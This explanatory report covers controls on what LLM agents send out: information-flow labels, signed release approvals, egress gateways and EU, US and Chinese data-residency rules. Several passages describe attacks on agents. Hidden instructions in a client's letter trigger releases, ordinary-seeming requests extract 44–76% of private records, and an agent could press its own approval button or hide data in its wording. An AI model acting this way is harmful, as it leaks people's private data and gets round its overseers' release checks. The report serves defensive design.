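| What? | One total for the whole project | A line for each person reveals their pay |
| Who? | A partner of the firm | An instruction in the client's letter triggers the release |
| Where? | Only in the step that sends the report to the lawyer | The agent puts the total in a web search |
| When? | After the partner has read the final version | The agent adds a figure after the approval |

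A rule for one question does not make up for a missing rule for another. If a partner approves "the report" and no rule limits its contents, the agent could include the salary table. A rule that permits only a total gives little protection if a hidden instruction can determine which numbers the agent adds up.

FIDES policies can depend on the form of the data being released. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a policy can allow it where it would refuse free text. FIDES can also restrict who decides on a release. If a firm drops the secrecy check and applies only the integrity check, secrets can still leave, but only when trusted data led to the decision, which researchers call robust declassification. The analyst could then tell the agent to send the lawyer the salaries, but text in the client's letter could not trigger the same release. That rule would be too permissive here, because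 the analyst may read the salaries but has no authority to release them.

Garby and colleagues criticise exceptions that depend on the form of the data because a reviewer looking at a particular run cannot tell an intended release from a leak that happened to have the right form. In LLMbda, loosening a label is a separate command that a reviewer can find in the program. They also proved that endorsement, which makes data count as more trustworthy, cannot make secret data count as public. The same proof would show that declassification, which makes secret data count as public, cannot make untrusted data count as more trustworthy. The planner can still endorse too much, and both successful attacks on Randori went through an endorsement.

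A third option is to let a language model decide. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that hold someone's private records and receive requests from other people. Fu and colleagues had found that office agents overshare even when nobody is trying to trick them. Shim's team tested recipients who tried to trick the assistant with ordinary requests that contained no hidden instructions. The recipients presented the disclosure as joint work on a shared document, learned private information from what the agent left unchanged when tidying a list, or split the request between two channels.

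The agents' instructions told them to check identity and obtain consent before sharing information. When the agents had one detailed version of these instructions, the new requests extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with at most 3.0% for older attacks. The agents often did not recognise that they were being asked for information, so they never began the checks.

Their own system, FlowSeal, labels the private records by owner and uses code that the agent cannot bypass to check every outgoing tool call. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model sees only the protected records and the proposed message, and answers "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, the new requests obtained 0.5% to 2.3% of the items. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the request to tidy a list obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with another defence and none from one with FlowSeal. Agents with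 FlowSeal still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative.

This combination depends on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always blocks unknown recipients, leakage in one of the tests was 1.3%, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. A rule that always allows them raised leakage to 24.9%. Their proof that private records cannot reach an unauthorised recipient therefore holds only if the separate model never makes a mistake, and they report that it sometimes misses paraphrases and sometimes blocks messages that merely mention a record. They did not test hidden instructions, which could also affect the model's decisions.

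The harmless tasks did not involve sending any private data. In a separate test, where the owner of the records would agree to share them if asked, FlowSeal passed on 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for the instruction-based defences. Its agents also asked for consent less often. This would be a serious drawback for the consulting firm, because its task requires sending the lawyer something that depends on private data.

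A partner would probably judge better than a model whether the total reveals too much, but has time for far fewer decisions. The partner's approval changes the label only inside the firm's system. The mail service and the lawyer's computer do not read the firm's labels, so anyone else who has to check the decision needs a signed record of it.

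## Signed release: authorising one artefact for one recipient

A signed record of the partner's decision has to identify exactly what the partner approved. "The cost report" is too vague, because the agent may have written several drafts and could change the file after the partner has read it. A release authorisation is a signed statement, in a form that software can check, that one identified artefact may go to one identified recipient under stated conditions. It differs from the credential that lets the agent use the mail service, which covers any email the agent might send.

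### Treating a generated file as an asset

Most firms know who looks after each contract and who may have a copy, but an agent's output usually starts as a file in a working folder, and nobody has decided either of these things. To treat the file as an asset, the firm gives it an identity, an owner, a label and a record of its sources, and by default doesn't let it leave until somebody authorises it.

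A file name doesn't reliably identify a file, because two drafts can both be named cost-report.pdf. Release systems use a cryptographic hash instead. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop after "dog" it begins ef537f25.

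The hash also changes when no reader would notice a difference. Saving the same report as a PDF again usually updates a date inside the file, so the release system treats it as a new artefact. Records about the file need a fixed layout for the same reason. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that approves individual agent actions and sorts the fields of each record by name before hashing it, so that programs writing the same fields in different orders get the same hash.

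The lawyer also receives the email text and the file name, so the hash should cover them. The software can list the hash of each part in a short file, called a manifest, and then hash the manifest.

The owner is the person who answers for the file, here the partner in charge of the client. The label, which comes from information-flow control, allows only the analyst and her manager to read the draft. The record of sources, or lineage, lists the files and versions that the agent used. The label cannot replace the lineage, because many sources could produce the same label. If a time sheet later turns out to be wrong, the firm can use the lineage to find every report that relied on it.

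Lineage can leak data. If it contained the hash of a single salary, anyone who obtained it could work out the salary by hashing every whole-euro amount up to a million until one matched, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The firm should therefore keep the lineage internal and put only a reference number in the record that accompanies the report.

The firm can choose which actions count as a release. *A Compromised AI Server Must Not Become a Map of the Enterprise* (Das, 2026) proposes rules for office assistants that treat displaying an output on a screen, passing it to a tool or writing it to the agent's memory as releases. This definition is broader than the firm needs for a draft that its own analyst will read, but it covers chat exports and monitoring logs, which a rule about outgoing email would miss.

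### From proposal to receipt

The release of the cost report would have these steps:

1. The agent saves the report and asks to send it to the lawyer for the billing dispute. It has neither a signing key nor direct access to the outgoing mail server.
2. Software outside the agent copies the report and the covering email to storage that the agent cannot change, and hashes them. The copy stays in quarantine, where only reviewers can open it. If the agent then improves the report, the new version is a new artefact and needs its own request.
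3. The software looks up the lawyer's address in the firm's directory. It adds the label and the results of the data-loss prevention check for the reviewer to see.
4. The partner reads the quarantined copy and signs a record that contains its hash, the recipient, the purpose, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
5. The mail gateway hashes the message it is about to send and compares the result with the record. It also checks the signature, the recipient, the time and the number. If everything matches, it marks the number as used, writes a receipt and sends the message.
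6. The firm stores the mail service's report on delivery as a separate record.

The signed record might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
record:         release-0417
artefact:       cost-report.pdf
artefact_hash:  7c1e...90b2
email_hash:     e04a...51d7
owner:          partner in charge of the client
new_label:      analyst, manager, lawyer
lineage:        internal record L-2291
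recipient:      lawyer@lawfirm.example
gateway:        outgoing-mail-1
purpose:        advice on the billing dispute
approved_at:    2026-10-20 14:05 UTC
expires_at:     2026-10-20 14:35 UTC
single_use_no:  83d1...4fc6
policy:         client releases, version 12
approved_by:    partner, key P-07
signature:      (covers every line above)
```

To produce the signature, the partner's software hashes all the lines above it and combines the result with a private key, a secret number that only the partner can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly these lines. The gateway would catch the following changes:

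| Change after approval | What the gateway finds |
|---|---|
| One character of the report | The file's hash differs from the one in the record |
| The address on the email | The address differs from the recipient in the record |
| The recipient in the record | The signature does not match the record |
| The expiry date in the record | The signature does not match the record |
| Nothing, but the agent sends the report a day late | The record has expired |
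| Nothing, but the agent sends the report twice | The number has already been used |

In every case the gateway refuses the release and the partner has to sign again, because the gateway cannot distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from an altered figure.

The expiry time limits how long an approval stays valid after the facts behind it change. Das's sample record, for a report to a company's own lawyers, expires after 15 seconds, and the passes in Wang's tests lasted five minutes. Such short periods suit a file that is ready to send. The half hour in the sample allows for a brief mail server outage.

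The gateway has to check the single-use number and mark it as used in one step, as with the shared allowances that Zhou and Zhang propose. Wang's gate does this in one database transaction, which either completes fully or changes nothing, and writes the receipt in the same transaction. When eight processes presented the same approval at once, the gate accepted it only once.

This works only within one database. Wang acknowledges that two gateways with separate databases could each accept the same approval once. The sample record avoids this problem with a field that names one gateway. Das's records also have this field.

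Wang also found that an early version of the gate read the clock before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so an approval that expired during the wait could still have passed. The corrected gate reads the clock after the wait. A message may still leave shortly after its approval expires, because the gate checks the expiry time before the message is sent.

A receipt shows that the gateway allowed the transfer, but not that the transfer happened. In another test, Wang stopped the program after the gate had recorded its approval but before the program sent anything. The number was used up, but no file had gone out. The gate correctly refused a second approval, and a separate recovery program then sent the saved original. Recovery is harder with email than with the file storage in this test, which could refuse to create the same file twice.

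In the test system, the service that stored the files checked that a receipt matched the request, but it could not confirm that the gate had issued the receipt. Anyone with the service's access credential could have forged one. The consulting firm's mail gateway should therefore check the partner's signature itself rather than accept a program's report that another component has done so.

### Older systems with the same problem

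Governments have long needed to move single documents from a more secret network to a less secret one. Between the networks they place a guard, a device that passes only what its rules allow. In a common arrangement, a person with release authority reviews a message and signs it together with a security label, and the guard checks the signature and the label. RFC 2634, a 1999 email security standard, supports signed labels of this kind. It also defines a receipt that the recipient's software signs, which gives the sender evidence that the message arrived and that its signature was valid.

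Guards often convert files to a simpler format to remove hidden content. Conversion changes the hash, so the firm would have to convert the report before the partner signs it. Software that rewrites outgoing text to destroy hidden codes, such as Metere's egress monitor, would also have to run before signing.

Secure research environments apply release control to statistics. They let researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax or health data, without taking copies away. A researcher who wants to publish a table submits it, and trained staff check whether it could reveal something about a particular person or company. Common rules of thumb require each figure to be based on at least ten people and limit how much of a total can come from one contributor. Checkers also have to consider what each table reveals when combined with earlier ones.

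The consulting firm's report would fail the ten-person rule because it draws on the salaries of six analysts. A checker might still release it, but only after considering whether the lawyer could work out anyone's pay. A hash cannot automate that judgement, but the firm could borrow the rules of thumb to decide which reports need a closer look.

Software makers sign their products for a different reason, to give customers evidence that a program came from the right source code and that nobody altered it on the way. With in-toto, an open framework, the owner of a project signs a list of steps, such as testing and packaging, and names who may carry out each one. Every step produces a signed record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A customer can check that the approved people did each step and that the files match from one step to the next.

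SLSA, a related set of graded requirements, covers how far customers can trust such records. At the highest of its three levels for building software, the build service signs the record and the developer's build steps cannot reach the signing key. An agent's lineage needs the same protection. If the model wrote the list of sources, it could leave one out, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction. The harness opens the files, so it can record and sign the list without the model.

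Neither in-toto nor SLSA determines who may receive a file. Even a perfect lineage record would show only that the cost report came from the salary table, which is a reason to handle the report carefully but doesn't authorise sending it.

### Proposals for agents

Several proposals from 2026 adapt these ideas to agents. Wang's ZeroGate gives an approval for one exact request, including the destination and the hash of the content. To find out which checks matter, Wang wrote 73 scenarios, adapted each to payments, email, software deployment and storage, and ran each version five times. The gate should have refused 1,360 of the resulting requests:

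| Checks in use | Requests wrongly allowed, of 1,360 |
|---|---|
| All checks | 0 |
| All except the evidence of a receipt | 80 |
| All except the match with the approved action | 140 |
| All except whether the approval is still current | 240 |
| Only the match with the approved action | 1,200 |
| Only whether the operation and resource are on a list | 1,300 |

Checking that an action matches the approved one is therefore not enough, because a stolen, expired or already used approval still matches the right file. The numbers in the table depend on how many scenarios of each kind Wang wrote, so they do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Wang also wrote the rules and the expected answers, so the zero in the top row is mainly evidence that the program follows its specification.

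Wang describes the guarantee as an implication, which in a simplified form is

Admit(P, a, t) ⇒ Decide(a, t) = execute.

If the gate admits an action under an approval, an approver deciding afresh at that moment would also allow it. This assumes that the original decision was sound, that the approval records every fact that mattered to it, and that those facts are still true. If the firm dismisses the lawyer after the partner has signed, and nobody updates the gate's data, the gate will still send her the report. The gate may also refuse a good request because its approval has expired.

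The system also made 4,800 real writes to cloud storage to test whether obtaining approval in advance saves time. Advance approval made the last step faster but the whole process slower. In 95% of cases the last step took at most 9.8 to 11.4 milliseconds, depending on how many requests ran at once, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the system requested approval at the end. With one request at a time, the average for the whole process rose from 53 to 4,257 milliseconds, because nothing was sent until the whole batch had been approved. The difference hardly matters for the cost report, which the partner will need minutes to read.

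He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, handle changed facts by including the evidence in the approval. Their system is for agents that manage computer infrastructure. It turns an agent's request into a structured description, called a contract, and hashes the evidence for it. Human and automated reviewers sign the contract and the evidence together, so nobody can reuse their approval for another request or after the evidence has changed. Before acting, a component called the broker compares the evidence with the current situation. In the firm, the evidence could include the lawyer's appointment, so her dismissal would stop the transfer.

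Only risky requests go to a person. He and Yu calculate a score for each contract C:

R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B stands for how much the action affects, P for the extra privileges it needs, D for the sensitivity of the data, I for how hard the action is to undo and U for uncertainty about the evidence. Security staff set the weights α to η by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with expert judgement. An email to an outside lawyer would score highly on D, and on I because nobody can take it back. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent requests an export of database logs to diagnose a fault. The system refuses if policy prohibits the export. Otherwise it requires the removal of sensitive data, automated review and several human signatures.

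He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts, 150 of which concerned data, and ran each contract five times. The system chose the same review path as a panel of three experts in 96.8% of cases, and it needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a system that sends everything to a person. It wrongly allowed 0.4%, which would be ten of the 2,500 attempts if the rate covers all of them. The test ran on one workstation with simulated target systems. He and Yu list simpler alternatives, such as human approval alone, but give no error rates for them to compare with the 0.4%. One unsafe export every 250 attempts could be a lot for a firm whose agents send hundreds of documents a day.

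A transfer can also create a new resource, such as a sharing link. Suppose the agent delivers the report through a shared folder. The partner has approved the report and the folder service has accepted the request, but the link that comes back may work for anyone who has it. The system in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) quarantines whatever an agent obtains, such as an account, a password or a server, and asks the provider for authenticated information on what it can do. It activates the resource only if those capabilities are within the task's limits, and each later use needs a single-use permit. The limits apply to everything under the same authority, so an agent cannot get a second resource by repeating the request under a new number.

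In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, the two harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. These are small tests of cases that Zhu and Wang chose themselves. Their formal proofs cover more, but assume that every acquisition and every protected action passes through the system, and that the provider's information is complete enough to reveal what a resource can do.

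*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) borrows from internet routing, where signed records state which network may announce which addresses. At the start of a session, the firm's policy engine issues a signed envelope that lists the actions the agent may take. A gateway outside the agent compares each request with the envelope and signs a receipt whether it allows or refuses the request. Receipts for refusals show an investigator what a misled agent tried to do. As in Nelson's protocol, delegation cannot widen the permissions.

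An envelope of this kind could allow the firm's agent to use the email tool, but the partner would still have to approve the particular report. The draft is also inconsistent about who signs the envelope. In the introduction, the authorising organisation does, but in the list of checks, the gateway verifies the signature with the agent's own registered key. Read literally, the second version would let anyone who controls that key write the agent's permissions.

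Das's proposal is closest to the firm's case. Software encrypts the agent's output with a key the agent doesn't have. A checking stage compares the output with current policy, writes a receipt to protected storage, and only then issues a permission naming the output's hash, the recipient and the gateway. The gateway decrypts and sends the output if all of these match and the receipt exists. Das's sample permission has no signature, so an outsider could not verify it without access to the receipt store. It also doesn't name an approver, so it would not show who made the decision.

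Das also proposes a budget for what an agent reveals over time. Each release uses up part of the budget, and starting a new chat does not reset it. This is meant to address the problem of two harmless totals that together reveal a newcomer's salary. Measuring how much a report implies is the difficult part, and the draft leaves it to an unspecified scoring step.

| Proposal | What one approval covers | Tests |
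|---|---|---|
| Wang | One exact request, with the hash of its content | 4,800 cloud storage writes, 1,460 constructed requests, ten tests of faults and competing requests |
| He and Yu | One contract with its evidence | 2,500 attempts on one workstation, simulated targets |
| Zhu and Wang | One resource the agent has obtained, then each use of it | 60 constructed sequences, 18 cases with containers |
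| Michalak | The kinds of action allowed in a session | None, a specification |
| Das | One output for one recipient through one gateway | None, a specification |

The last two are individual Internet-Drafts, like Nelson's, and the Internet Engineering Task Force does not endorse a draft by publishing it. Michalak's expired in October 2026 without entering any of the streams through which a draft can become a published standard. Das's runs until 28 February 2027. An adopter would need to look into patent claims on both. Das connects the ideas to an international patent application, and Michalak's company, Nivalto, filed a patent disclosure about Michalak's draft in April (IETF, 2026).

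### Who may sign

The right to sign a release comes from the organisation or person responsible for the information. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that "no automated system generates authority of its own". A program may be technically able to sign, but its signature counts only within limits that somebody with the authority has set.

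A policy service can sign routine releases under rules that a partner has approved. For example, it could sign reports that contain one project total, come from a team of ten or more and go to a lawyer on the firm's list. It would send everything else to the partner. The service applies its rules the same way every time, so it also repeats any mistake in them. Bucci and Lu point out that a technical permission always leaves out part of the intention behind it, such as a purpose or an unwritten condition. A human delegate might stop and ask, but software goes ahead whenever its rules allow.

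The drafting agent should not approve its own work or have access to the approver's key. Otherwise, an agent that operates the partner's web browser could press the approval button. Firms can guard against this by keeping the key on a separate device that shows the recipient and requires a fingerprint or a PIN. For the most sensitive releases, they can require more than one signature, as He and Yu do for exports, or split the power to release among several people, a set number of whom must agree, as Das suggests for legal and financial documents.

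The gateway must also stop accepting a partner's signatures if the partner leaves or loses the key. He and Yu's system raises a counter whenever it withdraws permissions, and its broker rejects certificates that carry an older value. In their tests, which all ran on one machine, the new value reached 95% of brokers' checks within 12.4 milliseconds. If the broker cannot get the current value, it refuses high-risk actions. Bucci and Lu note that a withdrawal and a transfer can still happen at the same moment, and advise organisations to decide beforehand whether a transfer already under way may finish.

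### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that somebody used a particular key on a particular record. It does not show whether the decision was sound, and Wang lists a sound decision among the assumptions. If the partner approves a report that reveals an analyst's pay, the gateway will check the hash, confirm that nobody has altered the report, and deliver it.

Hidden content makes this worse because the partner sees only the visible pages but signs a hash of the whole file, and so also authorises any hidden sheet or tracked changes. The firm can reduce the risk by converting the report to plain pages and asking the partner to review that version. This would not remove a message the agent has encoded in its choice of words.

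The signature does not show that the partner read the report, either. The system can record that the partner opened the file and how long it stayed open, but the partner may not have been reading it. He and Yu name careless approval as a remaining risk of their design. They try to make review easier by showing people a short structured contract and the evidence rather than the agent's whole reasoning. For the cost report, a useful summary would state the recipient, the sources, and every figure that derives from a salary. The summary has to be right, because an approver who relies on it may never open the report. Approval fatigue makes careless approval more likely as the number of requests grows.

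The evidence behind an approval can also be false. He and Yu's system detects evidence that lacks a valid signature, but it cannot recognise a false statement from a source entitled to sign. If an analyst enters the wrong hours in a signed time sheet, the report's total will be wrong even though its lineage is complete and its approval is valid.

Signed records are still valuable when something goes wrong. If a salary figure turns up in the opponent's court papers, the firm can compare the hash of the leaked file with its receipts to see which version went to whom and who approved it. Bucci and Lu add that a record's weight as evidence depends on how an organisation creates, protects and keeps it. A partner who shares a signing key with an assistant can later deny any particular signature, and the firm could not prove otherwise.

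## Data residency: where prompts, files and outputs are processed and stored

The partner's signature covers the delivery of the report to the lawyer. By then the harness has already sent parts of the client file and the salary table to the model provider many times, and the provider's machines may be in another country. Data residency is a requirement or commitment to store data, and sometimes process it, in a given place. It can come from a law, a client's contract or a setting that a cloud company sells.

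### Storage, processing and legal reach

Storage concerns saved copies, such as the provider's conversation records. Processing happens when the model reads a prompt and produces an answer, and it may leave no saved copy. A provider could store a firm's conversations in Frankfurt but run the model in Ohio, so that every prompt and answer crosses the Atlantic. A residency setting that covers only storage would allow this while working as described.

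Who can open the data from elsewhere also matters. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) describes how TikTok kept European users' data on servers in the United States, Malaysia and Singapore but let staff of its parent company, ByteDance, open it from China for work such as data analysis and customer support. Ireland's data protection authority found that this broke the EU's data transfer rules and fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly for failing to tell users about the transfers. The Irish High Court upheld the fine on 3 June 2026.

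The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addresses such access in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). According to a summary on JD Supra, the guidelines treat remote access from outside Europe as making the data available there, even if the data only appears on a screen during technical support. A provider's engineer outside Europe who opens the firm's prompts to investigate a fault could therefore cause a transfer, even though the stored copy never moved.

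Legal reach means which courts and authorities can compel disclosure of data, and it depends more on the provider than on where the data is stored. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control in response to a valid order, wherever the data is. Microsoft acknowledged in France in 2025 that it could not truly guarantee sovereignty to its customers, according to Techzine's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework shaken to its vore*.

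Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; official text on EUR-Lex), a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the transfer has another ground in the regulation. An American provider with servers in Frankfurt could thus receive an order that American law requires it to obey and European law does not recognise. Choosing the Frankfurt region does not remove this conflict. The firm can avoid most of it by using a provider without an American parent or by running a model on its own machines, and can reduce the consequences by sending less data. Encrypting stored files with a key that only the firm holds also helps, but an ordinary hosted model can only process readable text.

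### Where the salary figures go

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for credit in the United States. The agents replaced a rules engine that kept customer data in fewer places. They added two points where data could leave the permitted environment: the model endpoint (the server address that receives prompts) and the retrieval store (a searchable copy of documents from which an agent fetches passages). Before the system could go live, its operators had to show where it processed customer data at every step.

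The consulting firm would have to trace the salary figures through at least these places:

| Place | What arrives there | Does the model provider's residency setting cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Whatever the agent has read so far, again at each step | Only if the setting covers processing |
| Provider's saved conversations | Prompts and answers | Normally, but records kept to detect abuse may have separate terms |
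| Retrieval store | Passages copied from the client file | Only if the same provider hosts the store |
| Tools | Search terms, email text, attachments | No, each tool has its own location |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and results | Not if another company runs the monitoring service |
| Memory | Figures kept for later tasks | Only if the same provider hosts the memory |
| Backup provider | The whole prompt, whenever the first provider fails | No |

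A firm could truthfully tell its client that it uses a model with European data residency while its monitoring service copies every prompt to a server in Virginia. The firm's own systems, including backups of logs and agent memory, have to meet the same residency requirement.

The location of the endpoint may also change from one request to the next. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, a paper on making agents more reliable, note that cloud platforms offer region as a setting that software can change while an agent is working. Their system sends the same request to several endpoints at once, so that a slow or broken one does not hold up the task. It adds endpoints until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds reaches a target. If the system estimates an 80% chance for each of two endpoints, the chance that at least one succeeds is

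1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.96,

so a target of 95% would send the salary table to both. The system never credits a single endpoint with more than 98%, which means that any higher target always produces at least two copies. It ranks endpoints by estimated quality, reliability and delay, and the formula has no term for the law that applies in each place. An operator with residency duties would have to remove the forbidden endpoints before the ranking starts.

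### Transfers out of the European Union

The GDPR allows personal data to be sent to a third country, meaning one outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), if the transfer meets the conditions in Chapter V. The salaries are personal data because they relate to identifiable employees, so the firm needs a legal ground for each recipient in a third country, whether that is the model provider, the monitoring service or a lawyer in New York.

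The simplest legal ground for sending personal data outside the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a firm usually relies on standard contractual clauses, a Commission template in which the recipient promises to respect European rights. The firm must also assess whether local law would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise. TikTok had done both, but the Irish regulator rejected its argument that Chinese authorities had no legal basis to demand data held outside China. A group of companies can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which a regulator must approve and every member must follow.

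The July 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so an operator who relies on it has to check that its provider has joined. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

The future of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework is uncertain. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down two earlier EU-US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework against companies, without giving a reason. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), points out that the adequacy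 decision had explicitly relied on the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asks the European Commission to assess whether the ruling affects that decision.

Noyb, the privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, called the ruling the collapse of the framework. Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, was drafting a new challenge in August. US and EU officials disagree with him. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, sees no practical change because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and leaves the other transfer tools untouched, although the Commission had not finished its assessment. Propp and Swire (2026) also reject the claim that the ruling undoes the separate mechanism through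 which Europeans can complain about American surveillance.

In a second case, still pending, Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has appealed against a 2025 judgment by the EU's General Court that upheld the framework. According to the National Law Review, that judgment appears to rest on American law as it stood in July 2023, so even if Latombe loses, the appeal might not settle what the FTC ruling means. The framework is still valid, but the harness sends prompts at every step, so an annulment could make the whole workflow unlawful on the day of the judgment. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) advises companies to review their fallback arrangements. For an agent's operator, this could mean signing the standard clauses now and testing the same task on a European endpoint.

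One exception in Article 49 covers transfers that are necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The firm could use it to send the report to a lawyer in New York who needs it as evidence for the billing dispute. It would be much harder to use for sending data to the model provider, because an agent could write the same report with a model in Europe, so the transfer would not be necessary. As a last resort, Article 49 also allows transfers that serve a compelling interest of the sender, but only if they are not repetitive and concern few people. This would be hard to apply to an agent that sends the salary table with every prompt, because those transfers are repetitive. The sender must also inform both the regulator and the people concerned.

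### The American and Chinese rules

The US Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on 8 April 2025, mainly governs who can access the data. It names six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and also covers companies and people that those countries own or control. The rule applies to Americans and American companies once a transaction involves, within twelve months, health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, or human genomic data on more than 100 people.

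The rule prohibits selling such data to the covered parties. Contracts with suppliers, employees or investors from those countries are lawful only with security measures that the US government has specified. An American operator therefore has to know who controls the model provider and every tool vendor. A server in Virginia can fall under the rule if a Chinese-owned company runs it. The rule also counts anonymised and encrypted records. The consulting firm's six salaries are far below any threshold, but a client's customer database might be large enough for the rule to apply if the firm's American office gave it to an agent.

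China's rules look at the kind of data and the number of people. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 provides three routes for export: a government security assessment, a standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification. Provisions of March 2024 set the thresholds for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure, counted from 1 January each year:

| Personal data sent abroad | Requirement |
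|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three routes |
| 100,000 to under 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Exporting any amount of data that the authorities have designated as important requires an assessment. Chinese regulators, like the EDPB, count remote access from abroad as an export. If the consulting firm had an office in Shanghai, an agent in Europe that opened that office's personnel files would be exporting them.

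An exemption covers staff data that an employer needs abroad to manage its personnel, but a dispute over a client's bill is a different purpose. If the salaries counted as sensitive, the firm would need a standard contract or certification even for one analyst's data. The 2021 law also forbids handing personal data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, which would matter if the dispute went to trial in Europe.

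### Regional options from the main providers

The large providers all let customers restrict location, but the restriction may cover storage, processing or both. These were the main choices in 2025 and early 2026:

| Provider | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | Processing in one region, anywhere in an EU or US zone, or worldwide. Stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography in all three cases |
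| Amazon (Bedrock) | Processing in one region, in a group of regions such as those in the EU, or worldwide |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Processing in one region, in a group of regions, or through a global endpoint that gives no control over the place |
| OpenAI (its own service) | European processing for eligible programming requests, and European storage for new business versions of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic (its own service) | Processing in the United States only, at a higher price, or worldwide. Customers could get European processing by using Claude through Amazon or Google |

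Data residency options vary by model and feature and change often, so the firm needs the provider's current terms for the exact service it will use. The worldwide options are often cheaper, so a programmer may easily pick one without considering the law.

A provider may also offer only some of its features on servers in a given country. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents search thousands of pages of electricity rate filings for Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company that is not allowed to send sensitive regulatory data to cloud services outside Canada. When the company deployed the system, its main provider could analyse images only on servers outside the country.

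### Keeping restricted data off foreign servers

The most direct technical method is regional pinning, which fixes the permitted endpoint in the harness's configuration. If each region has its own domain name, the egress gateway can then use an allow-list to block every other endpoint. If one domain serves all regions and a field in the request sets the region, a gateway that checks only domains can't distinguish European requests from American ones. Either the gateway has to read that field, or the harness has to set it where the agent can't change it.

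If a firm keeps all processing in one region, it may lose access to a model it wants for work that isn't sensitive. It could instead sort requests by sensitivity before any large model receives them. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) proposes a small classifier that runs inside the operator's network and labels each request by difficulty (simple, medium or complex) and by whether it contains personal data. Requests with personal data go to a local endpoint, and the others can go to a cheaper or more distant one. If the classifier is less than 80% confident, it treats the request as complex and containing personal data, so the request stays local.

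Dey reports 99.2% accuracy, near-perfect detection of personal data and a delay of 7 milliseconds per request. In a benchmark of 600 banking and technical queries, the average response was 39% faster than when one large model handled every query. The reported cost savings are less clear. The abstract gives 33 to 52%. For a mix of mostly simple requests, a comparison table gives 53%, but the paper's formula gives 74%.

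The benchmark provides little evidence about residency. It ran in a single Amazon region in the United States, so no request crossed a border or had to be stopped from crossing one. The 99.2% accuracy is also for all six labels combined. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would mislabel about 80, and an unknown number of those could be personal data labelled as harmless. The confidence threshold catches only the mistakes that the classifier makes with low confidence.

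An agent's requests would also be harder to classify than the bank's queries. The classifier reads only the first 128 tokens of a request, roughly a hundred English words. Dey considers this enough because a query is rarely longer, but an agent's prompt can contain a conversation and several files. At the consulting firm, the classifier might read only the instruction to prepare a cost report and miss the salary table. A firm could instead use the source labels from information-flow control to decide where to process a prompt, which would keep the whole prompt in Europe as soon as the agent opened the table.

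If a firm redacts personal data first, it can use a model hosted elsewhere to process the rest. PayPal's gateway masks values inside a prompt, whereas the system that Guda and colleagues describe never sends the model a document. One program extracts only the fields needed for the decision, then a redaction proxy between the agent and the model deletes free text and removes personal details or replaces them with placeholders. If the result still fails a check, the system stops and sends the case to a person. The list that links placeholders to real identities never leaves the controlled environment.

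About four in five applications were resolved on the same day, compared with a typical two to three days before the agents. The rest, including some unusual cases that did not fit the fixed fields, went to human review. These results come from a consultancy's account of one American deployment and cover the whole workflow, so they do not show the effect of redaction alone.

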